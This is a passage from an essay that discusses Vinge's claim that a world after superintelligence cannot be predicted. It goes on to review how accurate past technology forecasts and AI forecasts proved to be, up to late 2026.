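RandomBlue is a player that picks each move by lottery, using your own percentages for what Deep Blue would do in that position. Like Deep Blue, it will play about four apparent blunders. Before any given move, you are exactly as unsure about RandomBlue as you would be about Deep Blue. But if a move by Deep Blue looks terrible, you have probably missed something, whereas a terrible-looking move by RandomBlue is probably as bad as it looks. So you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

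This is consistent with giving the same percentages for both players, because your expectation about the result comes from knowing how each player chooses its moves. To get from the percentages to a result, you would have to follow every possible game to its end, which nobody can do.

How confident you should be that the smarter player will win depends on how much better that player is. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by only 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. It had lost to him a year earlier, even though it could search more positions. As Arbital's *Deep Blue* notes, later programs play much better with much less computing power, and betting on one of those against a human is safe.

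Kasparov's reaction to Deep Blue shows how people who can't follow a machine's reasoning can read human traits into it. Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) reports that when the computer turned down a short-term advantage, he thought it was "showing a very human sense of danger". An author who makes her superintelligence cautious or proud may be doing the same.

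The main difference between chess and the world is that everyone knows what a chess player wants. If nobody knows what a superintelligence wants, we learn very little from predicting that it will succeed. But Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that we may be surer of an agent's strategies than of its goals. Someone who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could tell that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. An author can likewise predict with some confidence that a superintelligence would gather energy, but with much less confidence how it would use that energy.

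### The 1998 discussion

Hanson's 1998 *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* collected comments from 13 people and Vinge's replies. A two-week debate followed on an email list. Vinge noticed that most people he had talked to before doubted that anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human, while this group more often doubted his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

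The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ideas that people had been calling "the singularity": that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will exist, and that the world afterwards will be unpredictable. He thought that the first two could be true and the third false, and that including the third in the definition created "a mental block". (David Chalmers later left it out. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence, in which each generation of intelligent systems creates a more intelligent one.)

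Bostrom also pointed out that if people could foresee nothing about the world after a singularity, they would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well. This is a problem for Vinge's essay, which urged people to use their freedom to set the initial conditions. Vinge admitted that it might not be clear which conditions to choose, but his advice is useful only if people can foresee some of the results.

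The futurist Anders Sandberg worried that people ended discussions by saying that nobody can predict anything after the singularity, much as a believer might by saying that something is the will of God. Hanson complained that some of Vinge's fans rebuked others for trying to analyse what might come next, and he asked Vinge to rebuke those fans.

Some people compared humans facing superhuman minds to insects facing humans. Finney (1998), a programmer on the email list, replied that insects predict what they need to about us quite well. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, some of whom do want to catch them. Fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside people without understanding them. We might similarly be able to predict a few simple things about superhuman minds. That is fair, but simple predictions could hold up well and still miss the event that matters most, just as a butterfly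 can't foresee that someone will build a car park on its meadow.

Hanson thought the comparison with animals was wrong. A goldfish can't understand us because it can't think abstractly at all. Humans can, so they should be able to understand at least the general nature of a more capable mind, if slowly. Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim, but he had come to find a milder picture more plausible. People are aware of only a small part of what goes on in their minds, and a superhuman mind might be the same. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, while an enormous amount of unconscious processing gave it extraordinarily good intuitions. An author could write such a character, as long as she didn't have to show where the intuitions came from.

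Vinge and Hanson ended up disagreeing less than the phrase "opaque wall" suggests. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, concluded that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". Vinge's more careful wording was that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, which Hanson found little to object to. Hanson thought the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected the world to become that strange within a few years of superhuman AI.

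Hanson doubted this because computers had become vastly faster over the previous century, but progress had not sped up much. But those computers were tools for human researchers, while Vinge was writing about machines that would do the research. If Hanson was right about the timing, a world five years after AGI could still be fairly easy to describe.

Another participant suggested that "horizon" would be a better word than "singularity", since people who became more intelligent could see further ahead. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, agreed that it would look like a horizon to someone who became superhuman, but he wondered whether they would still be the same person. A child develops from an embryo, yet it would be odd to call the child simply an improved embryo.

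Despite his own claim, Vinge said he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds, and that if they arrived gradually, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death".

### Is "singularity" a useful word?

Some philosophical critics would drop the concept altogether because they think the word has neither a literal nor a metaphorical meaning. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does when x is zero. Such points appear in equations but probably never in nature, so a literal technological singularity will probably never happen. The word could be a metaphor for ever-faster progress, but data that seem to show this often fit an S-shaped curve just as well.

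This objection is stronger against forecasts of endless acceleration than against Vinge. He told the 1998 commenters that he didn't think anything would become infinite. He had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where a simple model fails and people need a more complicated one. The shape of the curve also doesn't settle whether people could understand superhuman minds, which would be just as hard to understand if progress slowed down after producing them. The three-step argument doesn't need the word "singularity", so abandoning the word wouldn't refute it.

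### Jameson's different limit

The Marxist critic Fredric Jameson also thought that people couldn't imagine the future, but for reasons unrelated to superhuman minds. In *Progress Versus Utopia* (1982), he argued that the deepest purpose of science fiction is to dramatise "our incapacity to imagine the future". Its writers set out for the unknown and end up stuck in the "all-too-familiar". He thought this happened because every society's institutions, culture and ideology limit what its members can imagine, not because the writers lacked talent.

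One of Jameson's examples is *Andromeda* (1958), a Soviet novel by Ivan Efremov about a peaceful, classless world. Jameson looked for the places in that world where trouble still appears. An exhausted and depressed administrator recovers by doing physical work at a remote ocean laboratory. His successor causes a fatal accident and spends time on an island where misfits and offenders live. Efremov imagined a society without conflict but kept something like a clinic and a prison camp on its edges.

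Jameson found a similar contradiction in George Orwell's *1984*. The rulers have perfected surveillance technology, yet Orwell also wants to show that science can't advance without freedom of thought. Both readings in effect check whether an imagined world is consistent with its own premises.

Jameson's wider thesis is hard to test, partly because he chose the novels himself. Familiar flaws in a utopia support his thesis, and he can treat a utopia that seems to succeed as an exception. He wrote that *Roadside Picnic*, a novel by the Strugatsky brothers, "miraculously becomes" the utopian text he had called impossible. He also believed that most science fiction doesn't seriously try to imagine the real future, but makes readers see their own time differently, as the distant past of some other world. If so, it would be unfair to count its familiar details as failed predictions.

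Jameson's limit is less permanent than Vinge's, because a different society would let people imagine different things. *Fredric Jameson on Why Socialists Need Utopias* (Jameson, 2023) argues that socialists can revive utopian ideals by showing that change is possible. Political change wouldn't help with Vinge's limit, because overcoming it would take a better mind.

Vinge's limit should affect only worlds that contain superhuman minds. *Andromeda* is about human beings, so Vinge's argument can't explain why Efremov kept the island. Jameson's closed society could explain it. So could the habit of borrowing from familiar examples, which psychologists found when they asked people to draw aliens. All three may affect an author who describes a world after superintelligence. If she gives that world a prison, the reason is probably not that she can't understand a superintelligence.

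### What an author can still describe

Physical limits apply to any mind, however intelligent. In the 1998 discussion, Nielsen gave the example that, as far as physicists can tell, no signal can travel faster than light. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so a governor at one edge who asked the other edge for instructions would wait about 200,000 years for a reply. A galactic empire run day to day from one capital is therefore implausible. People can also discover new limits without knowing what future machines will look like. In 1982, physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Vinge accepted that Nielsen had shown some clear goals to be unattainable.

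Selection also allows some predictions. If some groups of minds copy themselves and spread while others stay put, the groups that spread will eventually make up most of the population, whatever they think about. Bostrom expected superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. But selection requires competition, which a single superintelligence in control of everything could prevent.

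If people know what a superintelligence is trying to achieve, they can predict results without knowing the steps. An author who assumes that it wants to cure cancer, and that a cure is possible, can write without explaining the treatment that hardly anyone dies of cancer. Bostrom thought that the best guide to the world after a singularity might be the values of the people who build the superintelligence. He accepted that they might accidentally give it values they never intended. Even if they avoid that mistake, some goals are too vague for people to predict much from them. Nobody knows what the universe would look like if a superintelligence arranged it to contain as much pleasure as possible.

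Particular acts are much harder to describe. The author can't explain how the cancer treatment works, or write the argument that wins a superintelligence a court case. She also can't work out the culture of minds that merge and separate, including what they would find funny. Human culture might be almost as difficult. Vinge once imagined a world in which people could achieve any goal they could state and measure, and asked, "So, what do you do after that, Human?" Inner life may be the hardest to describe. Bostrom noted that even if we knew the future would be full of extreme bliss, we might have no idea what that bliss would feel like.

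Scenes in novels consist mostly of acts, jokes and feelings. An author who sets a dinner party after a singularity will probably base the conversation on dinners she has been to, even if she doubts that anyone will still hold them. Her scenes can therefore be much more familiar than the future she expects. The broad outline of the society she depicts, such as how far it has spread, how much energy it uses and whose goals it serves, is better evidence of a bias toward the familiar, because she could have reasoned about those things.

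## Past visions of the future compared with what happened

Nobody can yet check a description of the world after superintelligence, but we can check descriptions of the years 2000, 2014 and 2020 that were written long before those years arrived. Even leaving aside predictions about AI, many of the best-known ones contain more change than actually happened, whereas a bias toward the familiar should have led to too little.

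### A hundred inventions by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average was 2 ("Okay") or better, and about 45% passed. Among the highest-rated forecasts were the widespread use of computers in business and satellites that broadcast directly to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives received some of the worst ratings.

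A hit rate of 45% doesn't show that Kahn and Wiener expected too much. If they had given each innovation a 45% chance, they would have been exactly right. But they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, and Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, took this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive. He also pointed to a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour mean a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the main hundred likelier than that. On this reading, they expected about twice as many innovations as they got. (They also wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future, so the reading is open to dispute.)

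The economist John Kay found that most of the overestimates in a Hudson Institute report from the same year were outside electronics (*The future is not what it used to be*, 1998). The institute's futurists expected personal flying platforms, giant supersonic jets and programmed dreams. In 1998 cars still ran on petrol, and flying across the Atlantic was much the same as in 1969.

Kay thought that anyone who extended the earlier pace of change in transport, materials and medicine would have made the same mistake. In 1939 people normally crossed the Atlantic by ocean liner, and thirty years later they could do it in six hours by jet. So the futurists of 1967 kept a familiar rate of change, the one they had lived through. Keeping today's rate of progress in an imagined future extends the present just as keeping today's offices does, but it can produce far too much change.

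Albright's experts judged about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. Albright thought this was because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, and kept doing so. But according to Kay, the Hudson Institute's futurists expected people to use terminals connected to one enormous central computer, and didn't foresee that people would own computers themselves.

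Albright's scoring did not penalize Kahn and Wiener for that omission. Forecasters lose points when an innovation they listed fails to arrive, but not when they fail to list one that does. They can therefore look too bold by this measure even if they left out the biggest changes of their time.

### Why the scores run from 3% to 76%

Other reviewers have found hit rates far higher and far lower than Albright's. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, took 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". The average rating was 0.76.

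Kott and Perconti scored forecasts generously, counting one as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had built and tested the system, put it on sale or used it experimentally. They contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had succeeded. Fye and colleagues required the event to happen within a margin of the predicted date equal to 30% of the forecast's length. They would count a 20-year forecast as a failure if the technology arrived seven years early, while Kott and Perconti would count it as a success.

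In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, commissioned a larger review from the firm Arb Research. Arb searched about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and scored the predictions it found. It judged 171 of the predictions made at least 30 years ahead to be right, 218 wrong and 69 ambiguous or near misses. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky left out the last group, which gives a hit rate of 44%. He thought this was respectable for writers who seemed to be making casual guesses.

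The software engineer Dan Luu thought Karnofsky had been too generous. He argued that near misses should count as misses, and if all 69 doubtful cases are counted that way, the success rate falls to 37%. Luu would also have excluded many of the predictions that Arb marked as right. One was that something "may well" happen, which can't turn out false. Another was a series of questions about whether computers would make professional sport less interesting.

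Luu had done his own review of people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, grading their predictions exactly as written. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business author Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others could not be scored because their predictions were too vague or mostly too far ahead. One of Kurzweil's business partners had credited him with 86%, citing the same list of predictions that Luu scored at 7%.

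Kurzweil, for example, expected robotic leg supports to let paralysed people walk by the early 2000s. Luu marked this wrong because hardly anyone was using them in 2022, even if a prototype existed. Under Kott and Perconti's rule, a good enough prototype would have made the prediction right.

Hit rates also depend on how daring the predictions are. Heinlein got credit for predicting that there would be no time travel. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. Anyone can get a high hit rate by predicting that little will change, so a high hit rate doesn't show that someone had a good picture of the future.

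Reviewers agree much more when they apply similar rules to the same predictions. The futurist Andy Hines had scored his own and his colleagues' forecasts at about 67%, and wondered why Albright's experts had been so much harsher on Kahn and Wiener. He checked the hundred innovations himself and found that 49% had clearly occurred, close to the experts' figure, and that another 25% had nearly occurred. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model score the predictions in one of Asimov's articles. The model gave the same score as Arb to seven of the ten predictions that both had identified.

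### The year 2000, seen from 1900

Around 1900 a French toy manufacturer commissioned a set of picture cards called "En L'An 2000" ("In the Year 2000"). The Public Domain Review's *Lost Futures* reports that Jean-Marc Côté drew the first fifty, meant for cigarette boxes, and that other artists added more. The cards show flying taxis, battles in the air, and machines that sweep floors, make clothes and hatch eggs. On one card, pupils in a classroom learn through wires. Others show a whale pulling a bus and a room heated with radium.

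The artists were right about egg incubators and electronic music. They overestimated how much people would fly around town, what radium could do and how many chores machines would take over. They did not foresee the computer, and they imagined much less change in people than in machines. Women still wear long skirts and elaborate bodices, even for underwater sports, as Rare Historical Photos points out in *The 19th-century postcards of Jean-Marc Côté that predicted the world*. On the card about cleaning floors, a maid still does the work, with an electric scrubber instead of a brush. In reality, live-in maids had almost disappeared by 2000, and most women worked outside the home.

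But these were novelties for smokers. An artist may have kept the clothes so that people would see the joke at once, without believing that fashion would stand still. It was also possible to imagine women's lives changing. The French illustrator Albert Robida drew an opera audience going home by air in the year 2000, and The Public Domain Review's *Leaving the Opera in the Year 2000* points out that some of the women are flying their own aircraft. (The officers in the picture still carry swords.)

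In December 1900, John Elfreth Watkins Jr. published "What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years" in the Ladies' Home Journal, claiming to have consulted "the most learned and conservative minds in America". He correctly predicted that people would send photographs over any distance by telegraph, or at least its successors, and that doctors would see a beating heart inside a living chest.

In many of his other predictions, he overestimated how much would change. He expected rats and mice to be extinct and wild animals to survive only in menageries. He also expected electric ships to travel from New York to Liverpool in two days, and Nicaragua and then Mexico to ask to join the Union. He predicted that America and its possessions would have 350 to 500 million people, but the 2000 census found about 281 million in the United States.

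Watkins expected far too little of flight, whereas the French artists expected far too much. He wrote that airships would never compete with ships and land vehicles for passengers or freight. Evidently, people who lived at the same time and knew about the same machines could make opposite mistakes about them.

The same passage shows why it would be hard to calculate a hit rate for Watkins. He added that every military nation would keep airships for war and that scientists would use them to make observations high above the earth. If "airships" means aircraft in general, both claims came true. A reviewer could therefore score the passage as one failure or as two successes and a failure. The Long Now Foundation notes that each of his numbered predictions is a similar bundle of loosely related claims.

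### Did futurists overlook social change?

People often say that futurists overestimate physical technology and underestimate social change, and some data support the first half of that claim. Kott and Perconti's 38 forecasts about sensing, communication and other uses of information scored 0.87 on average, while the 43 about weapons, vehicles and armour scored 0.65. Albright found a similar gap. Nearly all these forecasts were that something would exist, so most of the errors were things that had not appeared. But "physical technology" is too broad a category, because it includes the computer, which some forecasters underestimated.

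The evidence for the second half is mostly anecdotal. *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (The Frailest Thing, 2018) quotes the historian Jill Lepore on a 1968 book of predictions for 2018. She found that most of the machines people expected now exist, but that most have had "consequences wildly different from those anticipated in 1968".

Arb separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would affect the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives the results for all predictions and for the purely technological ones, so subtracting the second from the first gives a rough count for the rest. The table leaves out ambiguous cases and near misses.

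| Author | Right about technology | Right about its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Total | 110 of 216 (51%) | 61 of 173 (35%) |

All three authors predicted technology more accurately than its effects. But predictions about society can be wrong because they expect too much change as well as too little. Heinlein, for example, expected far too much change in how people live when he imagined frail old people retiring to the Moon. Karnofsky's figures don't show how many of the errors came from expecting too much change.

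Some futurists have expected too much social change. Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock* (1970), thought that looser organisations would replace bureaucracies between 1995 and 2020. Watkins expected national borders in the Americas to change. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, whom Luu quotes, believed that most earlier futurists had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technology, which is the reverse of the popular saying. He tried to correct for this, and predicted that people would be living in many space colonies by about 2010.

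Perhaps these authors expected too much change in the subject they were thinking about, such as aircraft or government, and assumed everything else would stay the same. *The Jetsons*, a cartoon that began in 1962 and is set in 2062, has flying cars, but the mother is a housewife. Scroll.in notes that its gender roles seemed antiquated within decades. In 1962 fewer than two in five American women had a paid job or were looking for one, and by 2000 three in five did. That share had been rising since the late 1940s, so the writers could have extended the trend just as Kahn and Wiener extended the one in computing. They may not have thought of housework as something that was changing. The students who designed tools for limbless aliens similarly started from a hammer and changed the handle.

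This explanation rests on a handful of examples that fit it. To test it, researchers would need a list of the biggest changes of the past century, drawn up by people who hadn't read the old forecasts. They could then count how many each forecaster had included. Kott and Perconti did not count the technologies their forecasters missed, and call this perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. They argue that failing to foresee a technology is just as bad as predicting one that never comes.

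### Amara's law

Amara's law holds that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run, which would explain why some forecasts contain too much change and others too little. The law is attributed to Roy Amara, a president of the Institute for the Future in California. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978, though Ridley writes in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that nobody is sure when Amara made it. The computing pioneer J. C. R. Licklider quoted a similar "modern maxim" in 1965.

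Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives two reasons why people overestimate a technology's early effects and underestimate its later ones. Excited people forget the mundane obstacles that hold a technology back at first, and they overlook how its consequences compound, an error called exponential growth bias. Suppose a technology's effect starts at 1 and doubles every year, while enthusiasts expect it to grow by 10 every year. They expect 31 after three years, but the effect is 8. They expect 101 after ten years, but the effect is 1,024. The same forecast is too optimistic at first and too pessimistic later.

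The law as usually stated is too vague to test, though, because it doesn't define the short run or the long run. Bill Gates's version uses two years and ten, but when a journalist asked Robin Hanson about it for The Politic's *Robin Hanson, One [Futurist] to Rule Them All*, he said ten was probably the wrong number and preferred something like a hundred. A defender of the law can therefore nearly always find a time period that fits.

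Some indirect evidence doesn't favour the second half of Amara's law. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) used a formula to extend past trends in many technologies and compared the results with what happened. There was no significant bias in either direction up to 11 years ahead. Further ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than predicted, whereas Amara's law suggests it would be faster. But this is not really a test of the law, because the law is about people's expectations and these predictions came from a formula.

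Human forecasters don't fit the law well either. Kahn and Wiener expected too much even when looking 33 years ahead. Karnofsky describes two reviews of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. For 2009, reviewers found about as many true as false. For 2019, false ones outnumbered true ones by nearly three to one, although these predictions should have looked timid if people underestimate the long run. Luu objects that the reviewers could skip predictions, which makes the totals for both years unreliable.

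Both findings could still be true, because forecasters may expect too many technologies to succeed and also underestimate the few that do. Amara's law seems to work because people apply it to successes such as the internet. People don't usually cite it for failures such as mining with nuclear explosives, which forecasters overestimated in the short run and, so far, in the long run too.

### Which predictions survive

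A futurist who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% of them right can still advertise 20 successes. Luu found that most of the people he reviewed promoted their records in roughly this way. Vague predictions can also make a record look better than it is. John Naisbitt's *Megatrends* has chapters on subjects such as the move from an industrial to an information society, and Luu thought some of them held up well. But he found only one concrete prediction in what he read of the book, and it was wrong.

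People who choose examples of past predictions may prefer the wrong ones. The Saturday Evening Post (2011) points out that a correct prediction seems obvious once it has come true, while a wrong one sounds ridiculous. That may be one reason people still share pictures of flying taxis, and why old visions of the future have a reputation for being absurd.

A third kind of selection happens before publication. Publishers of tobacco cards and magazines were unlikely to print a forecast in which the year 2000 looked much like 1900, so published visions probably contain more change than most people of the time expected. Even if futurists usually predict too much change, ordinary people could still have a bias toward the familiar. We can't tell from the record, because few people in 1900 wrote down what they thought their great-grandchildren's working day would be like.

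Karnofsky tried to avoid choosing futurists for their successful predictions by picking three authors who were famous for their fiction. This is better than starting with famous predictions, but some selection bias may remain. If a novelist's ideas about the future had aged very badly, readers might have stopped buying the books, and the novelist would not have been famous enough to be picked.

No past case includes minds smarter than ours, and better sampling of past predictions can't fix that. Humans did all the inventing between 1900 and 2000, and some predicted technologies never appeared because nobody could make them work at a reasonable price. Superintelligence might remove that obstacle, so a post-AGI world could go beyond even the forecasts that were too bold for the twentieth century.

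Other predictions failed because people didn't want the product. Kay observed in 1998 that automated grocery stores were feasible but unpopular. A smarter inventor doesn't change what people want, so an author can apply this lesson to a post-AGI world with more confidence, if human customers still decide what happens there.

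## Predictions about AI compared with the record to 2026

People have been putting dates on AI itself since the 1950s, and the early dates were nearly all too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man can do. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists both forecasts, along with one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. A novelist who trusted Simon would have set a story in 1985 with no need for human workers, so whatever was wrong with these forecasts, they didn't keep too much of the present. (The archive lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so it can't show how often such forecasts fail.)

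Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reported that predicted dates for human-level AI were "all over the map", with no visible difference between experts and non-experts. They also examined five famous predictions in detail. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, thought that a small group of scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, expected much slower progress and was right. Yet Armstrong and colleagues thought that, by any reasonable standard available at the time, the Dartmouth group deserved more trust than Dreyfus.

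In 1993, Vernor Vinge gave a wider range, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't arrive before 2005, and as of December 2026 whether it will arrive by 2030 is still unknown.

Later forecasters made the same kind of mistake about particular jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He said it might take ten, but hospitals still train radiologists in 2026. Hinton had based advice about a whole profession on a forecast about reading scans, which is only part of a radiologist's work. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024 driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research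 Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as missed, including Hinton's forecast and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing public predictions, so its results probably reflect the people who make them more than forecasters in general.

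### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts collected before anyone knew the answers give a fairer sample. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered predictions from 169 people. Some were experts on AI or another risk, and others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections and wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to what AI then did.

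| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results are related, because anyone who failed to foresee how good language models would become was likely to get all of them wrong.

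The same people expected too much of green technology. The two groups' median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 0.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines removed only 0.01 million. So it's hard to attribute their errors about AI to a general belief that technology doesn't change.

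Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. The rule again did well overall, but AI was among the exceptions.

People who followed AI closely did better. Around the end of 2024, 421 readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its social media posts predicted how AI would score on various tests a year later. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Their forecasts were too high for one programming test (88%, against an actual score of 80.9%) and too low for a test of hacking skills (62%, against 82%).

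The FrontierMath forecast depended partly on when respondents answered. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median among those who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model was already out of date by the end of 2024, because o3 scored 24%. Later respondents started from a much higher score.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, went through 18 months of forecasts, his own included. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most forecasters expected. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He explains that AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was sensible caution, and it still produced forecasts that leaned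 toward the familiar. (His review covers a period when the faster trend continued. If progress had slowed, the same caution would have looked wise.)

He also admits to misreading the scores, though he studies AI for a living. On a curve like this one, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but it looks tiny. His mistake resembles exponential growth bias.

Even the boldest forecasters sometimes underestimated the pace of change. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like". Scott Alexander, who later worked with him on *AI 2027*, described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* as a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the four years that followed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the speed in the *AI 2027* scenario, and later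 raised this to about 75%. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It had the leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, as Todd notes, Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

It would be unfair to treat the whole shortfall in speed as an error. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI when they published, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

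### Mathematics

The largest underestimates were in mathematics. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5% on it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

Forecasters had also considered when AI might solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved problem of this kind. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 for an AI working on its own. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

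In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Two months later, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs.

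A few people had predicted this, including Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. A rival produced the first solution about 20 months later. This fits Todd's rule of thumb that when the head of an AI company says something will happen in six months, one should expect it in six to 18.

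Some of the low forecasts reflected the question's rules more than expectations about AI. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster whom the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed, noticed that the panel's question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication. He gave 2% for 2027 and 40% for 2030. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the 2027 question should resolve as "no", and Mayland's forecast will score very well even though the problem was solved before the deadline. The experts' median of 20% for 2030 may also reflect these rules, but a two-year wait can't explain much of the gap between 2026 and 2054.

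### Forecasts that changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, revised its forecast dates several times in 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed little.

The November revision was much bigger. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In August they had given less than a 4% chance of that by November, even under their most aggressive model. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher"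 in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Another forecasting group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, the news site Nextgov/FCW reported in November.

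Nobody will know until the end of 2027 whether the revised November dates are more accurate than the August ones. METR's estimate that overall progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7 is evidence against the August models, but METR wouldn't have been surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3.

Repeated revisions can still be informative. A forecaster who expects to move a date earlier next month should move it now, so a careful forecaster's revisions shouldn't run predictably in one direction. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later during 2025 and earlier in 2026, so its revisions show little sign of a consistent direction.

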